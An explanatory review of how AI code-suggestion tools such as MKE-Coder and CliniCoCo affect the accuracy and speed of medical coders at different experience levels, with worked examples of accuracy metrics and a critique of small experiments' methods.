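# How AI code suggestions change the accuracy and speed of medical coders at different levels of experience

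## Medical coding, coder experience and the measures used

After a patient leaves hospital, a medical coder reads the record and decides which standard codes for diagnoses and procedures apply. Many countries use a version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's code system, and several have adapted it. Taiwan also uses the American version, ICD-10-CM, which has around 70,000 diagnosis codes.

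Researchers have begun to give coders a code recommender, software that reads the record and suggests codes for the coder to accept, change or reject. A few small experiments have compared how much coders with different levels of experience benefit, and the results are commonly summarized as showing that novices gain the most and experts the least. How far that holds depends on what counts as a novice, a correct code and a faster coder, and these definitions differ between experiments.

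### From record to codes

In American hospitals, staff usually add test results, operation notes and other documents to the electronic record during a patient's stay, the attending doctor writes a discharge summary at the end, and the coder then assigns ICD codes (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*). Britain's National Health Service (NHS) prescribes four steps for the coder: analyse, locate, assign and verify (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022, *Automated Clinical Coding*).

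*Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example discharge summary from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. A 71-year-old man went home after an operation for a bladder stone and came back the same day, unable to pass urine. He also had high blood pressure and high blood lipids. To code a summary like this, the coder reads it for the conditions and what staff did about them (analyse), looks up each term in the index of the classification (locate) and picks a provisional code (assign). The coder then checks that code against the full listing, with its notes on what each code includes and excludes (verify). An ICD-10-CM code has three to seven characters. The first three give the category, here R33 for retention of urine, and the later ones narrow it down as far as the record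 allows.

The coder then puts the codes in order, with the principal diagnosis first and the secondary diagnoses after it. In this case the retention is the obvious candidate for principal diagnosis, but it is less clear whether to code the bladder stone. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the ICD-10-CM guidelines, an earlier condition gets a code only if it affected the patient's management, treatment or evaluation during the current stay. The stone is gone, so it may not qualify. If the notes tie the retention to the operation, the coder may need a different code. Two careful coders may disagree even on a summary of a few lines.

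The coders whom Dai and colleagues (2026) consulted start from the discharge diagnoses and turn most often to the medical history, operation note, pathology report and course of treatment. The operation note often has the anatomical detail that a specific code requires. Looking for evidence outside the discharge summary takes time. In the Chinese hospital records that You, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected for *MKE-Coder*, the summary averaged about 730 words and the whole record more than 80,000. Coders also cannot simply copy the doctor's list of diagnoses, because it may contain faults. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, sort these faults into vague entries (such as a stroke with no indication of whether a clot or a bleed caused it), wrong entries and missing ones.

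### Why errors matter

More than 30 countries pay hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, set by its diagnosis-related group, a class of stays that need similar resources. The codes assigned to a stay determine its group, and the main code usually has the most influence. A wrong code can therefore cause a hospital to be underpaid or overpaid, and Gan and colleagues note that the authorities may treat some errors as fraud.

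A coder's error count is a poor guide to what the errors cost, at least for secondary diagnoses. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, took 20 codes that tend to appear in expensive stays, deleted each one wherever it was a secondary diagnosis in a set of American admissions, and reassigned the stays to American payment groups. Only 6 of the 20 deletions changed any stay's payment group. Deleting the code for anaemia after acute bleeding changed the group for 8.6% of the stays that had it, while deleting the code for ventilator-associated pneumonia changed it for none of 114.

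A coding error that does not change the payment still enters the statistics. In Norway, an important purpose of coding is to give an overview of illness in the population, according to a parliamentary committee's summary in Stortinget's *Innst. 297 S (2016–2017)*. Scotland adds its codes to a national dataset used for health planning and epidemiology.

### Baseline error rates and times

Audits have found high error rates in unaided coding, though each audit counted something different. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 sampling survey by China's National Health Commission that found diagnosis coding at secondary and tertiary hospitals to be about 66.6% accurate.

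Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* that Norway's auditor general found up to 40% of main diagnoses for lung disease wrong in selected records. They date those records to 2017, but *Feil diagnosekoder gir dårligere styring av helseforetakene*, an article on the audit in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, gives January 2015 to November 2016. The auditors examined 600 stays for pneumonia or hip replacement at ten health trusts, so the 40% is a high figure for one group of diseases and weak evidence about Norwegian coding in general.

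A 2013 report by Socialstyrelsen, Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, found that 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong. The most common problem was a missing main diagnosis. The board checked the national patient register against coding rules, looking for obvious errors, under-coding and unspecific codes, so it would have missed codes that were plausible but wrong for the patient.

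Scandinavia's coding problems may be partly due to who assigns the codes. In the United States and Britain coding is a trained occupation, whereas in Norway and Sweden junior doctors commonly assign the codes and medical secretaries check them. But a trained workforce does not guarantee accurate coding. Across 32 British studies, accuracy ranged from 50% to 98%, with a median of about 83%.

Times per record vary even more. Gao and colleagues give 32 to 34 minutes for China, based on published statistics and an interview with coders at one hospital. The figure is a full-time month divided by about 300 cases, so it is an average over everything a coder does at work. For Taiwan, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) give about 30 minutes in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, and Dai, Wang and colleagues repeat that figure in 2024. Dai, Li and colleagues give 22 minutes for Taiwan in 2026,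 citing only a study of American coders for that figure.

Chen and colleagues (2021) timed eight Taiwanese coders working unaided and found a median of 5 minutes 39 seconds, although the same coders estimated 20 to 40 minutes in a questionnaire. In Gao and colleagues' pilot at a hospital in Jiangsu, unaided coders took about 17 minutes, judging from the reported savings. The gap between these figures must come partly from case mix, interruptions and what the coders had to read. Minutes saved in an experiment do not carry over to a working month, because the experiment may cover only part of the job.

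### Years as a measure of experience

Studies sort coders by years in the job, and they draw the lines in different places.

| Study | Country | Bands, in years of coding | Coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | China | under 2; 2 to 5; over 5 | 2 in each band |
| Gao and colleagues | China | under 1; 1 to 5; over 5 | 9 in all |
| Chomutare and colleagues | Norway and Sweden | under 5; over 5 | 4 and 11 |
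| Dai and colleagues (2026) | Taiwan | under 10; 10 to 24; 25 or more | 10 in all |

A coder with eighteen months' experience is a novice in the study by You and colleagues but a junior in the study by Gao and colleagues, whose junior band also includes coders with four and a half years. A coder with seven years' experience is advanced in both of these Chinese studies but falls in the lowest band in a Taiwanese study by Dai and colleagues, which compared coders' satisfaction across bands. Findings about "novices" from two of these studies may therefore describe coders with different amounts of experience. Where a band contains only two people, its findings may apply only to those two.

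Years of experience are also only a rough measure of skill. Dong and colleagues report that a Scottish coder handles about 60 cases a day, or some 13,000 in a year of 220 working days. A Chinese coder handling 300 cases a month codes 3,600 a year. The Scottish cases may well be simpler, but a year of experience can still include several times as much practice for one coder as for another. Coders may also have spent much of their career using different codes. Taiwan moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in the mid-2010s, so a Taiwanese coder with 25 years in the job by 2024 had spent more than half of them on the old codes. Specialty matters too, since a decade of coding heart patients does not give a coder ten years of experience with digestive disease.

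The unaided scores support this to a degree. Eleven of the 15 participants in the Scandinavian trial had more than five years' experience, yet without help the group coded only 60% to 62% of notes correctly. In Taiwan, Chen and colleagues tested eight coders, who scored from 0.652 to 0.980 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. That is a very wide spread for one hospital's coding staff, but the paper does not report their years of experience, and different coders had different records, so it is impossible to tell how much of the spread comes from experience.

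### Scoring a coder's accuracy

"Accuracy" has no fixed meaning in this field, as Gan and colleagues complain at some length, and measured results can depend heavily on the definition used.

Suppose a patient comes in with pneumonia and also has type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The reference codes, which the study treats as correct, are J18.9, E11.9, I10 and I48.91. The coder enters five codes, of which J18.9, E11.9 and I10 are right. I48.20 is wrong because it means chronic atrial fibrillation, and nothing in the record shows that the fibrillation is chronic. J45.909 is wrong because it means asthma, which the patient had as a child and which played no part in this stay.

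- Exact-match accuracy is the share of records on which the coder's codes are the same as the reference codes, with none missing and none extra. This record fails, so it scores 0.
- Precision is the share of the assigned codes that are right: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of the right codes that the coder assigned: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

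The same work therefore scores 0%, 60%, 67% or 75%, depending on the measure. If the scorer compares only the first three characters, I48.20 matches I48.91, which raises precision to 80% and recall to 100%. Real audits show the same effect on a smaller scale. In Scotland in 2019–2020, the coding of main conditions was 92.5% accurate at three characters and 88.8% at four. Exact match is much stricter. In one British study of 50 hospital episodes, human coders scored 54% on it.

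None of the four scores accounts for the order of the codes. If the coder had listed high blood pressure first and pneumonia second, every number above would be the same, but the payment group would probably change.

The F1 for several records depends on how they are combined. Suppose the coder also handles a second record with a single correct code and assigns only that code, for an F1 of 1. Averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.83. Pooling the codes from both records first, which is the micro F1 that Chen and colleagues define, gives 0.73, because 4 of the 6 assigned codes are right and the records have 5 correct codes in total. The protocol for the Scandinavian trial, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding*, averages precision and recall over all records before applying the formula, which gives 0.84.

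Chomutare et al. instead counted correctly coded notes in their published results, for example 56 of 90. You et al. report their coders' accuracy without defining it.

### Who decides what is correct

All of these scores depend on the reference codes, which in the coder experiments are usually the opinion of one or two people. Chen and colleagues marked eight coders against the codes of a ninth, the most experienced. Chomutare and colleagues had one senior Swedish coder, who could discuss difficult notes with a Norwegian colleague, recode the 20 notes in their trial, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias. In the study by You and colleagues, the two advanced coders set the reference codes, and the paper does not report how often they disagreed.

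Skilled coders often disagree, so scoring accuracy against one coder's answers can be misleading. Chen, Hsu and Chen cite agreement between coders as low as 60% to 80% on complex cases. If two equally skilled senior coders agree on 75% of the codes in a hard batch and one is used as the reference, the other scores 75%, which a reader will take to mean that one code in four is wrong. A participant also loses the point for a correct code when the reference coder is plainly mistaken.

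This particularly affects the comparison between novices and experts. Hospitals have their own conventions, and a senior coder's reference answers reflect them. An expert trained elsewhere will therefore lose marks for following different conventions, while a novice trained by the reference coder will not. In the Scandinavian trial, 7 of the 15 participants were Norwegians, whose work on Swedish notes was marked against a Swedish coder's answers. The experiment by You and colleagues has a more basic limit. Its advanced coders set the standard, so it could not measure their own accuracy.

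The reference would be more reliable if several senior coders worked separately, then resolved their differences and published how often they had initially agreed. None of the three teams reports this agreement rate. Without it, a difference of a few points between two groups of coders could easily reflect one person's habits.

### Percentages, time and speed

Studies report gains in accuracy either in percentage points or as a relative change, and do not always specify which. If a novice goes from 60% to 66%, the gain is 6 percentage points, or 10% relative to the starting accuracy. If an expert goes from 90% to 94%, the gain is 4 points, or about 4% in relative terms. The novice gains more on both measures, but the expert has the larger relative reduction in errors. The expert's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, a cut of 40%, while the novice's falls from 40% to 34%, a cut of 15%. Whether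 novices gain most therefore depends on the measure used. A study by You and colleagues reports an 8.65% improvement in novices' accuracy but does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative change.

Changes in coding time are also easy to misread, because time per record and throughput (records per hour) are inverses, so the same change gives a different percentage in each. If a coder takes 30 minutes per record, or 2 records an hour, cutting the time by 34% brings it to 19.8 minutes, or 3.03 records an hour, which raises throughput by about 52%. Raising throughput by 34% instead gives 2.68 records an hour, or 22.4 minutes each, which cuts time by only about 25%. In general, cutting time by a fraction c raises throughput by c ÷ (1 − c), and raising throughput by a fraction s cuts time by s ÷ (1 + s).

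You et al. report that novices' coding speed increased by 34.15% with the recommender, but their chart shows speed in seconds, so the figure may be a fall in coding time. For a coder who takes 30 minutes per record, a 34.15% increase in speed would raise output over an eight-hour day from 16 records to about 21, while a 34.15% fall in time would raise it to about 24.

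## How a code recommender produces its suggestions

The recommender behind those figures is MKE-Coder, which You and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing designed for Chinese hospital records. For each diagnosis, it lists many possible codes, searches the record for sentences that support each one, discards the weak sentences, and accepts or rejects each code based on those that remain. A mistake at any of these stages changes the suggestions the coder sees.

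### One record in MKE-Coder

The team's example is a woman admitted to hospital with a painful, growing lump near the opening of the vagina. The preliminary diagnosis was an abscess in a Bartholin's gland, one of a pair of small glands there. Doctors drained the abscess, and tests of the pus showed gonorrhoea. That result changes the code, because the World Health Organization's ICD-10 puts an abscess of the Bartholin's gland under N75.1, among the diseases of the genitourinary system, but a gonococcal one under A54.1, among the infectious diseases.

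MKE-Coder starts from the doctor's list of diagnoses. The entries are short, at under four words on average, against nearly 15 in MIMIC-III, a collection of American hospital records that researchers often use. The program compares each entry with the descriptions in the Chinese medical insurance version of the ICD, which has 33,243 codes, and gives every code a weighted score:

similarity = 0.35 × edit-distance score + 0.35 × TF-IDF score + 0.30 × word-vector score

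The edit-distance score is high when changing a few characters would turn one phrase into the other. The TF-IDF score is higher when the phrases share words, especially rare ones. The word-vector score compares meanings, using lists of numbers that are similar for words that occur in similar contexts.

Suppose the doctor wrote only "Bartholin's gland abscess". The plain code might score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95 on the three measures, which gives 0.93 overall. The gonococcal code might score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85, or 0.71 overall. The wrong code is ahead, but this does no harm yet, because the program keeps the 50 best candidates for each diagnosis and leaves the choice to the later stages. (The paper is not consistent about this step. In another passage the team fills the 50 places by quota, 30 from edit distance and 10 from each of the other measures, and its dataset statistics give an average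 of only 13 candidates per diagnosis.)

Next, the program splits each candidate's description into keywords for the axes of the classification: cause, anatomical site, pathology and clinical manifestation. For the gonococcal code, the cause is gonorrhoea, the site is the Bartholin's gland and the manifestation is an abscess. The program adds synonyms and looks for sentences that contain these words. Searching a whole Chinese record would be slow, so the team asked experienced coders where the evidence usually is. They divided the ICD into 212 code groups and identified 88 places in a record that might hold evidence. For sexually transmitted infections, the coders pointed to the skin and mucous membrane examination, the genital examination and the test results. In each place, the program picks the sentence with the most keywords. It stops once its sentences cover every keyword or it has no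 places left to search.

For this patient, the recommender found two sentences. The first describes the lump and the preliminary diagnosis, which give the site and the manifestation. The second reports the drainage and the laboratory result, and only it gives the cause. A coder who stopped at the first sentence would probably have chosen the plain code.

A second model then scores how well each sentence matches the keywords, and the program drops any sentence that scores below 0.65. It also merges near-duplicates and counts how often each finding recurs, on the theory that doctors repeat what matters. On average, about three sentences per candidate remain.

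In the last stage, a language model receives the remaining sentences, each with its keywords, its section of the record and its number of repeats, followed by the description of a candidate code. The model fills in a blank with "yes" or "no", and the program recommends the codes that get a "yes".

The team removed parts of the system to measure what each one contributed. The full version was 74.32% accurate. Accuracy fell to 68.71% without the filter for weak sentences, and to 65.25% when the discharge summary replaced the retrieved sentences. Leaving out the section names, repeat counts and keywords lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the right sentences and discarding the wrong ones.

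### Scores without a coder

These scores come from 8,790 test records from hospitals in four Chinese cities. Besides accuracy, You and colleagues report a macro F1 of 72.61%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. MKE-Coder differs most on this measure from MSMN, an older program that matches text against several synonyms for each code. MSMN's accuracy was not far behind, at 68.50%, but its macro F1 was only 30.89%, which suggests that it did well on common codes and badly on rare ones. MSMN was slightly ahead on precision among the top five suggestions, at 94.57% against 92.73%.

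The lists of 50 candidates contained 95.55% of the correct codes. The remaining codes, about 45 per 1,000, never reached the evidence search, and no later stage could recover them. Lists of 100 would have contained more than 98%, but the team kept 50 for efficiency. If the accuracy figure counts codes in the same way, the later stages lost about 212 more per 1,000, so choosing among the candidates caused far more errors than failing to list the correct codes.

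Both kinds of error look the same to the coder, because the right code is missing from the suggestions and the coder has to find it in the classification without help. MKE-Coder starts from the doctor's list, so a condition the doctor left off has no entry to match. Missing entries are a common fault in Chinese records, and the 95.55% may not reflect this gap.

*KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that does not rely on that list. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to read the note and write a search query for each condition in it. The system then searches the full American code set, ranks the results and has GPT-4o check the best ones against the note. On a set of expert-coded American notes, the search returned an average of 467 codes per note. These included 73% of the correct codes, but only about 1 in 100 of the codes returned was right. Ranking cut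 the list to 49 codes, of which 11% were right, and these included 62% of the correct codes. The final check left 10 codes, of which 48% were right, and these included 53% of the correct codes.

A coder would therefore see about five correct codes and five wrong ones, and the system would have dropped roughly four other correct codes. A longer list would keep more of the correct codes but take longer to read. Chen, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the later stages cannot recover a missed candidate, except through a special check for codes that combine several conditions.

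### How well language models code alone

In 2024, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested four language models on medical codes. All four scored below 50%, according to Healthcare IT News' *LLMs are not ready to automate clinical coding, says Mount Sinai study*. GPT-4 did best, matching the exact ICD-10-CM code 33.9% of the time.

Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* then tested whether models did better when they could look up similar cases before choosing a code. The test used doctors' notes from 500 emergency visits and nine models, some of them small. Each model first described the diagnosis in words. A search found the ten most similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, along with how often each diagnosis occurred, and the model chose from those. Emergency physicians and two AI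 systems judged the codes without knowing whether a doctor or a model had assigned them. Every model did better with the lookup step, and many did better than the doctors who had assigned codes. But the test covered only the primary diagnosis of patients who went home from the emergency department, which is much easier to code than a long hospital stay with a dozen secondary diagnoses.

Scores are much lower over the full code set. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for the codes, it scored an F1 of 0.30 on the expert-coded notes and 0.31 on 500 records from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from a Boston hospital. Their own system scored 0.51 and 0.39 on the same two sets.

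Training a language model on coded notes improves its coding more than careful prompting does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tested two small Qwen models on MIMIC-IV. With prompting alone, the best micro F1 was 0.117 on the 50 most common codes and 0.030 on the full set. Training on coded notes, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and the training favours those with a higher F1, raised the best scores to 0.736 and 0.587. These are about the same as the scores of PLM-ICD, an older program that scores each code separately and does not write text, which got 0.735 and 0.596.

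Another approach is to make the model follow the structure of the classification. *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction* (Singh, Torres and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) describes a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained to start at the ICD chapters and work down to the individual codes. At each level it can choose only from the branches that the program offers, so it cannot invent a code. It scored a micro F1 of 0.709 on the 50 most common codes and 0.527 on 15,761 codes. It found 80% to 83% of the correct chapters on both tests, but only 70% of the exact codes on the small set and 49% on the large one.

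The models do badly on rare codes, which is visible in the macro F1 scores but not in these averages. The table also includes results from a hospital in Hebei province for CliniCoCo, the recommender that Gao and colleagues built for Chinese hospitals.

| Study | Codes in the test | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 50 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gao and colleagues | 671 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
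| Singh and colleagues | 50 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Singh and colleagues | 15,761 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Wang and colleagues | all with 10 or more training examples | 0.59 | 0.21 |

(The row for Wang and colleagues shows the version that they trained further on the codes it had missed.) In all three studies, the macro F1 is well above 0.6 on the common codes and about 0.2 to 0.25 on the large set. The score dropped even at the Hebei hospital, where the "full" set had only 671 codes. Many of them hardly ever appeared in the training records, so the model had little to learn from.

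Scores are also hard to compare across papers because the amount of training data differs. PLM-ICD scored 0.196 on the full set in the test by Singh and colleagues, who trained it on a few thousand notes. It scored 0.596 in the test by Wang and colleagues, who trained it on a far larger standard set that left out the rarest codes.

Some of the model's apparent errors may come from mismatches between the discharge note and the reference codes, which are the codes the hospital billed. Singh and colleagues describe a patient whose reference codes included high blood pressure and high blood lipids. The model found only the first, but the discharge note never mentions a lipid disorder. Reference codes can also omit conditions that the note does mention.

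Results also depend on the mix of cases. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* describes CODEXA, a code recommender for public hospitals. In an internal report of August 2026, its latest model had an F1 of 71% across all admissions. Many of those admissions were for kidney dialysis, which is so routine that the hospitals already code it automatically. With dialysis excluded, the F1 fell to 57.86% on about 32,000 complex acute stays.

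Higher scores usually come from easier or narrower tests. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.2% exact matches on real clinical notes, and 87.2% when only the category had to be right. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that training raised the F1 score of Meta's Llama 3 on exact codes from 0.180 to 0.704, but on synthetic notes. The trained model scored 0.629 when it also had to locate the supporting evidence.

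The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than GPT-4o, which is more than two years old, or the Qwen models, which are small enough to run on a single graphics card. The coder experiments used even older and narrower systems, so their results may understate how much a current recommender could help a coder. Dai and colleagues have since put a trained language model into use at a hospital in Kaohsiung.

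### What the coder sees

Two recommenders with the same accuracy can present their suggestions very differently. The simplest display is a bare list of codes. You and colleagues used MSMN this way in their experiment, so the coders using it could judge a suggestion only by going back to the record. MKE-Coder showed each suggested code with the sentences it had found for that code.

Easy-ICD, the tool in the Scandinavian trial, shows five to seven suggestions, a range Chomutare and colleagues chose after talking to clinical coders. Five come from a language model and two from a fuzzy-logic program, which works with partial matches. The list is shorter when both suggest the same code. The language model covers only 415 codes, all for diseases of the digestive system. Its top five suggestions had an F1 of 0.88 in technical tests, and 0.94 when the team left out the less common codes. Those scores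 are high, but the tool chooses among far fewer codes than a general hospital's coders do.

The Taiwanese tool by Chen and colleagues (2021) returns 20 diagnosis codes and 20 procedure codes. Its lists contained 87% of the correct diagnosis codes and 88% of the correct procedure codes. In its training mode, clicking on a code highlights the words that support it. Hospitals can add their own rules, such as rules for combination codes or for conventions their coders have agreed on.

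CliniCoCo lets the coder adjust how many codes it suggests. A slider from 0 to 1 sets the minimum score a code needs to appear, so lowering it adds both correct and wrong codes. The interface highlights the text behind each code and shows similar records that coders have already handled.

Those past records also affect the suggestions. The program finds the three most similar ones and weights them by closeness. Their codes make up 30% of the final score, and the model's own prediction makes up the other 70%. Suppose the model gives anaemia a score of 0.40 and the three past records have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the first two have the anaemia code, their weights add up to 0.8, and the final score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.52. Anaemia then appears on the coder's list with the slider at 0.5 but not at 0.6, whereas the model's score alone would have been too low at either setting.

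Gao and colleagues asked the coders in their pilot about these features. The coders tended to lower the threshold slightly. The team suspects that they did not fully trust the system and wanted to do fewer searches, which makes sense because deleting a wrong suggestion is usually quicker than looking up a missing code. The coders also wanted suggestions from the doctor's diagnosis list kept separate from those from the free text. They liked the similar past records, which the team thought might especially help less experienced coders.

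Neither Chinese experiment isolates the effect of displaying evidence. MKE-Coder shows evidence and also gives better suggestions than MSMN, so a coder who does better with it may be benefiting from either. Gao and colleagues compared CliniCoCo with a "black-box" version that only listed codes, but they describe that version as also lacking the collaborative methods from the earlier stages, so its model may have been weaker too. A clean test would show coders the same suggestions with and without the evidence.

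### How coders rated the evidence

You et al. had the intermediate coders read the sentences that MKE-Coder had retrieved for 100 records and rate how well each set supported its code. Almost half of the sets gave full support, which the team defined as enough for a coder to accept the code without reading the whole record. Nearly half gave partial support. For the abscess patient, a partial set might establish the site and the abscess but not the gonorrhoea, so the coder would only have to look for the cause. The remaining 3.84% gave no support.

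The coders also rated the sets of sentences as they were before the program filtered out the weak ones. Roughly a third of these sets gave no support for the code, about 31 percentage points more than after filtering.

The ratings are encouraging, but they come from the two intermediate coders who also took part in the experiment, and the paper does not report how often they agreed. The ratings also measure support for a code, not whether it is right. The program searches for sentences that share words with the candidate code, so it is much better at finding support for the code than reasons to reject it. For the abscess patient, the sentence about the lump would fully support the plain code N75.1, and only the laboratory result shows that it is wrong.

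Coders said that seeing the evidence made them trust MKE-Coder more, and that they were more tolerant of its mistakes because they could see how it had made them. This may make coders more willing to use the tool, but it could also lead them to accept a wrong code that comes with a convincing sentence. The paper does not report how often a fully supported code was wrong.

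## Experiments that grouped coders by experience

The main evidence on how the benefit varies with experience comes from an experiment with MKE-Coder and a pilot of CliniCoCo. Both took place in China, and together they tested 13 coders. The MKE-Coder experiment measured coders' speed and accuracy with and without the tool, and included the two intermediate coders who also rated its evidence.

### The MKE-Coder experiment

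You and colleagues picked 100 records at random from their test set. The records came from 22 departments, with more from oncology, haematology and cardiology and fewer from neurology, neurosurgery and ophthalmology. Two advanced coders, each with more than five years' experience, chose the codes that counted as correct. Two novices (under two years) and two intermediates (two to five years) then coded all 100 records three times, once without help, once with a bare list of codes from MSMN, and once with MKE-Coder's suggestions and evidence. Three weeks passed between conditions so that the coders' memory of the records would fade. The team does not state the order of the conditions.

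Every coder worked under all three conditions, so the experiment compares each person with themselves. This keeps an unusually talented novice from inflating the gain. But only four people used the tool, and none had more than five years' experience, so the experiment provides no evidence about how much experts gain.

| MKE-Coder compared with | Novices | Intermediates |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided coding, accuracy | 8.65% higher | 3.35% higher |
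| MSMN, accuracy | 6.66% higher | 3.30% higher |
| Unaided coding, speed | 34.15% faster | 37.38% faster |
| MSMN, speed | 26.02% faster | 33.00% faster |

The accuracy gains in the table are almost certainly percentage points, not relative increases. You and colleagues describe their results as gains and show the underlying scores only in two charts. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the percent sign for the difference between two percentages. For instance, they call the program's drop from 74.32% to 65.25% without the evidence search a decrease of 9.07%, although the relative decrease is 12.2%.

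If so, the team must have scored individual codes or given partial credit. With two coders and 100 records, marking each record right or wrong would produce band averages in steps of half a point, and 8.65 is not a multiple of a half. If they scored codes, a novice would get about 87 more right per 1,000 with MKE-Coder, and an intermediate about 34 more.

The speed figures must be relative changes, and they most likely mean that time per record fell by 34.15% for novices and 37.38% for intermediates. If they are increases in records per hour instead, time per record fell by 25.5% and 27.2%. Either way, intermediates sped up slightly more than novices.

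The team calls the novices' gains "notably significant" but reports no statistical test and no results for individual coders. Each band had two people, so the novices' average gain of 8.65 points could mean that both improved by about that much, or that one improved by about 17 points and the other did not improve at all.

### How much the bare list helped

The comparison with MSMN gives a rough idea of how much a bare list helps. Novices gained 8.65 points in accuracy over working alone and 6.66 points over using MSMN, so MSMN alone must have added 1.99 points.

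The time savings are measured against different baselines, so one can't be subtracted from the other. If a novice needs 100 minutes for a batch without help, the same batch takes 65.85 minutes with MKE-Coder. That is 26.02% less than with MSMN, so the batch would take 65.85 ÷ 0.7398 = 89.01 minutes with MSMN. The bare list therefore saves 10.99 minutes, and MKE-Coder saves another 23.16. For intermediates, the same calculation gives 6.54 and 30.84 minutes.

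| Source of the gain | Novices | Intermediates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: bare list from MSMN | 1.99 points | 0.05 points |
| Accuracy: further gain with MKE-Coder | 6.66 points | 3.30 points |
| Time saved: bare list from MSMN | 10.99% | 6.54% |
| Time saved: further saving with MKE-Coder | 23.16% | 30.84% |

(Both time savings are shares of the unaided time. If the published figures refer to records per hour, the bare list saved even less, about 6% for novices and 3% for intermediates.)

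The bare list barely changed intermediates' accuracy and saved them about one minute in fifteen. Novices benefited more, but the list accounted for less than a quarter of their total accuracy gain. On this evidence, a hospital would gain little from buying a tool like MSMN for coders with three or four years' experience.

MKE-Coder's higher accuracy probably accounts for some of the rest of the gain, because it was 5.82 points more accurate than MSMN on the full test set. Novices gained 6.66 points when they switched from MSMN to MKE-Coder, and they might have gained almost as much without the evidence display if they had simply accepted the suggestions. Intermediates gained only 3.30 points from the same switch, perhaps because they were already catching some of MSMN's mistakes.

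Most likely, the better suggestions produced much of the extra accuracy and the evidence produced most of the extra speed. A coder with a more accurate list still has to check it against the whole record, whereas a few relevant sentences from the record, shown as evidence, can replace much of that search.

### The CliniCoCo pilot

In a pilot published in December 2024, Gao and colleagues recruited nine coders from a hospital in Jiangsu province: interns with less than a year's experience, juniors with one to five years, and seniors with more than five. All nine coded the same ten records, but each worked in only one of three modes. In manual mode, coders had the raw record and looked up every code themselves. The simplified mode added a "black-box" list of suggestions. The full mode was the complete CliniCoCo interface. Everyone could first try the system on a separate record.

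This design keeps coders from seeing the same record twice, but with three levels, three modes and nine coders, it has only one coder per combination. A gain for interns is therefore the difference between one intern who had the tool and another who did not, and any difference in their ability counts as an effect of the tool. Such differences can be large, as the wide spread among the eight Taiwanese coders suggests.

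The ten records came from the test set of the Hebei hospital, one of the two hospitals whose data was used to train CliniCoCo, and involved a reduced set of 100 diagnosis codes. The team picked records so that no code appeared more than twice and the test included common, moderately common and rare codes. Records in the Hebei test set average 725 words and about five codes, so the ten records probably had around 50 codes in total, and each code changed recall by about 2 percentage points.

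The team also planted faults in the doctors' diagnosis lists. Experts first coded the real records in full. A program then made some diagnoses vague or wrong and deleted others, for a total fault rate of 30%, chosen to imitate the accuracy found in China's 2020 national survey. The pilot could therefore measure how often coders noticed and corrected a fault, as well as how many codes they got right.

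### What the pilot found

Interns improved the most. With the recommender, their recall was 0.26 higher and their precision 0.25 higher, on average. On a test of about 50 codes, the rise in recall means about 13 more correct codes. Seniors' F1 rose from 0.72 in manual mode to more than 0.93 with CliniCoCo. Their recall and precision with CliniCoCo were both 0.95, the highest of any group.

Recall also varied widely between records: for interns using the full mode, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.25, about as much as the gain of 0.26. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, an average over ten records would have a standard error of about 0.06. Variation between records is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but a difference between two interns could explain much of it.

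Interns who edited CliniCoCo's list of codes made it slightly worse on balance. Gao and colleagues ran the program without a coder at every threshold and plotted the number of correct codes it caught against the number of wrong ones it let through. The interns' results fell below that curve. The team attributes this to their limited knowledge of coding. Juniors and seniors using CliniCoCo did better than both the program alone and coders without it.

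Coders corrected about half as many of the planted faults manually as they did with CliniCoCo. The difference was largest for deleted diagnoses, which coders restored about three times as often with the tool. Coders can question a vague or wrong entry in the diagnosis list, but they have to find a deleted diagnosis in the free text. If the 30% fault rate held for these ten records, there were only about 15 faults, perhaps five of them deletions. The team averaged the correction rates over all the coders, so the results do not show whether interns or seniors benefited more.

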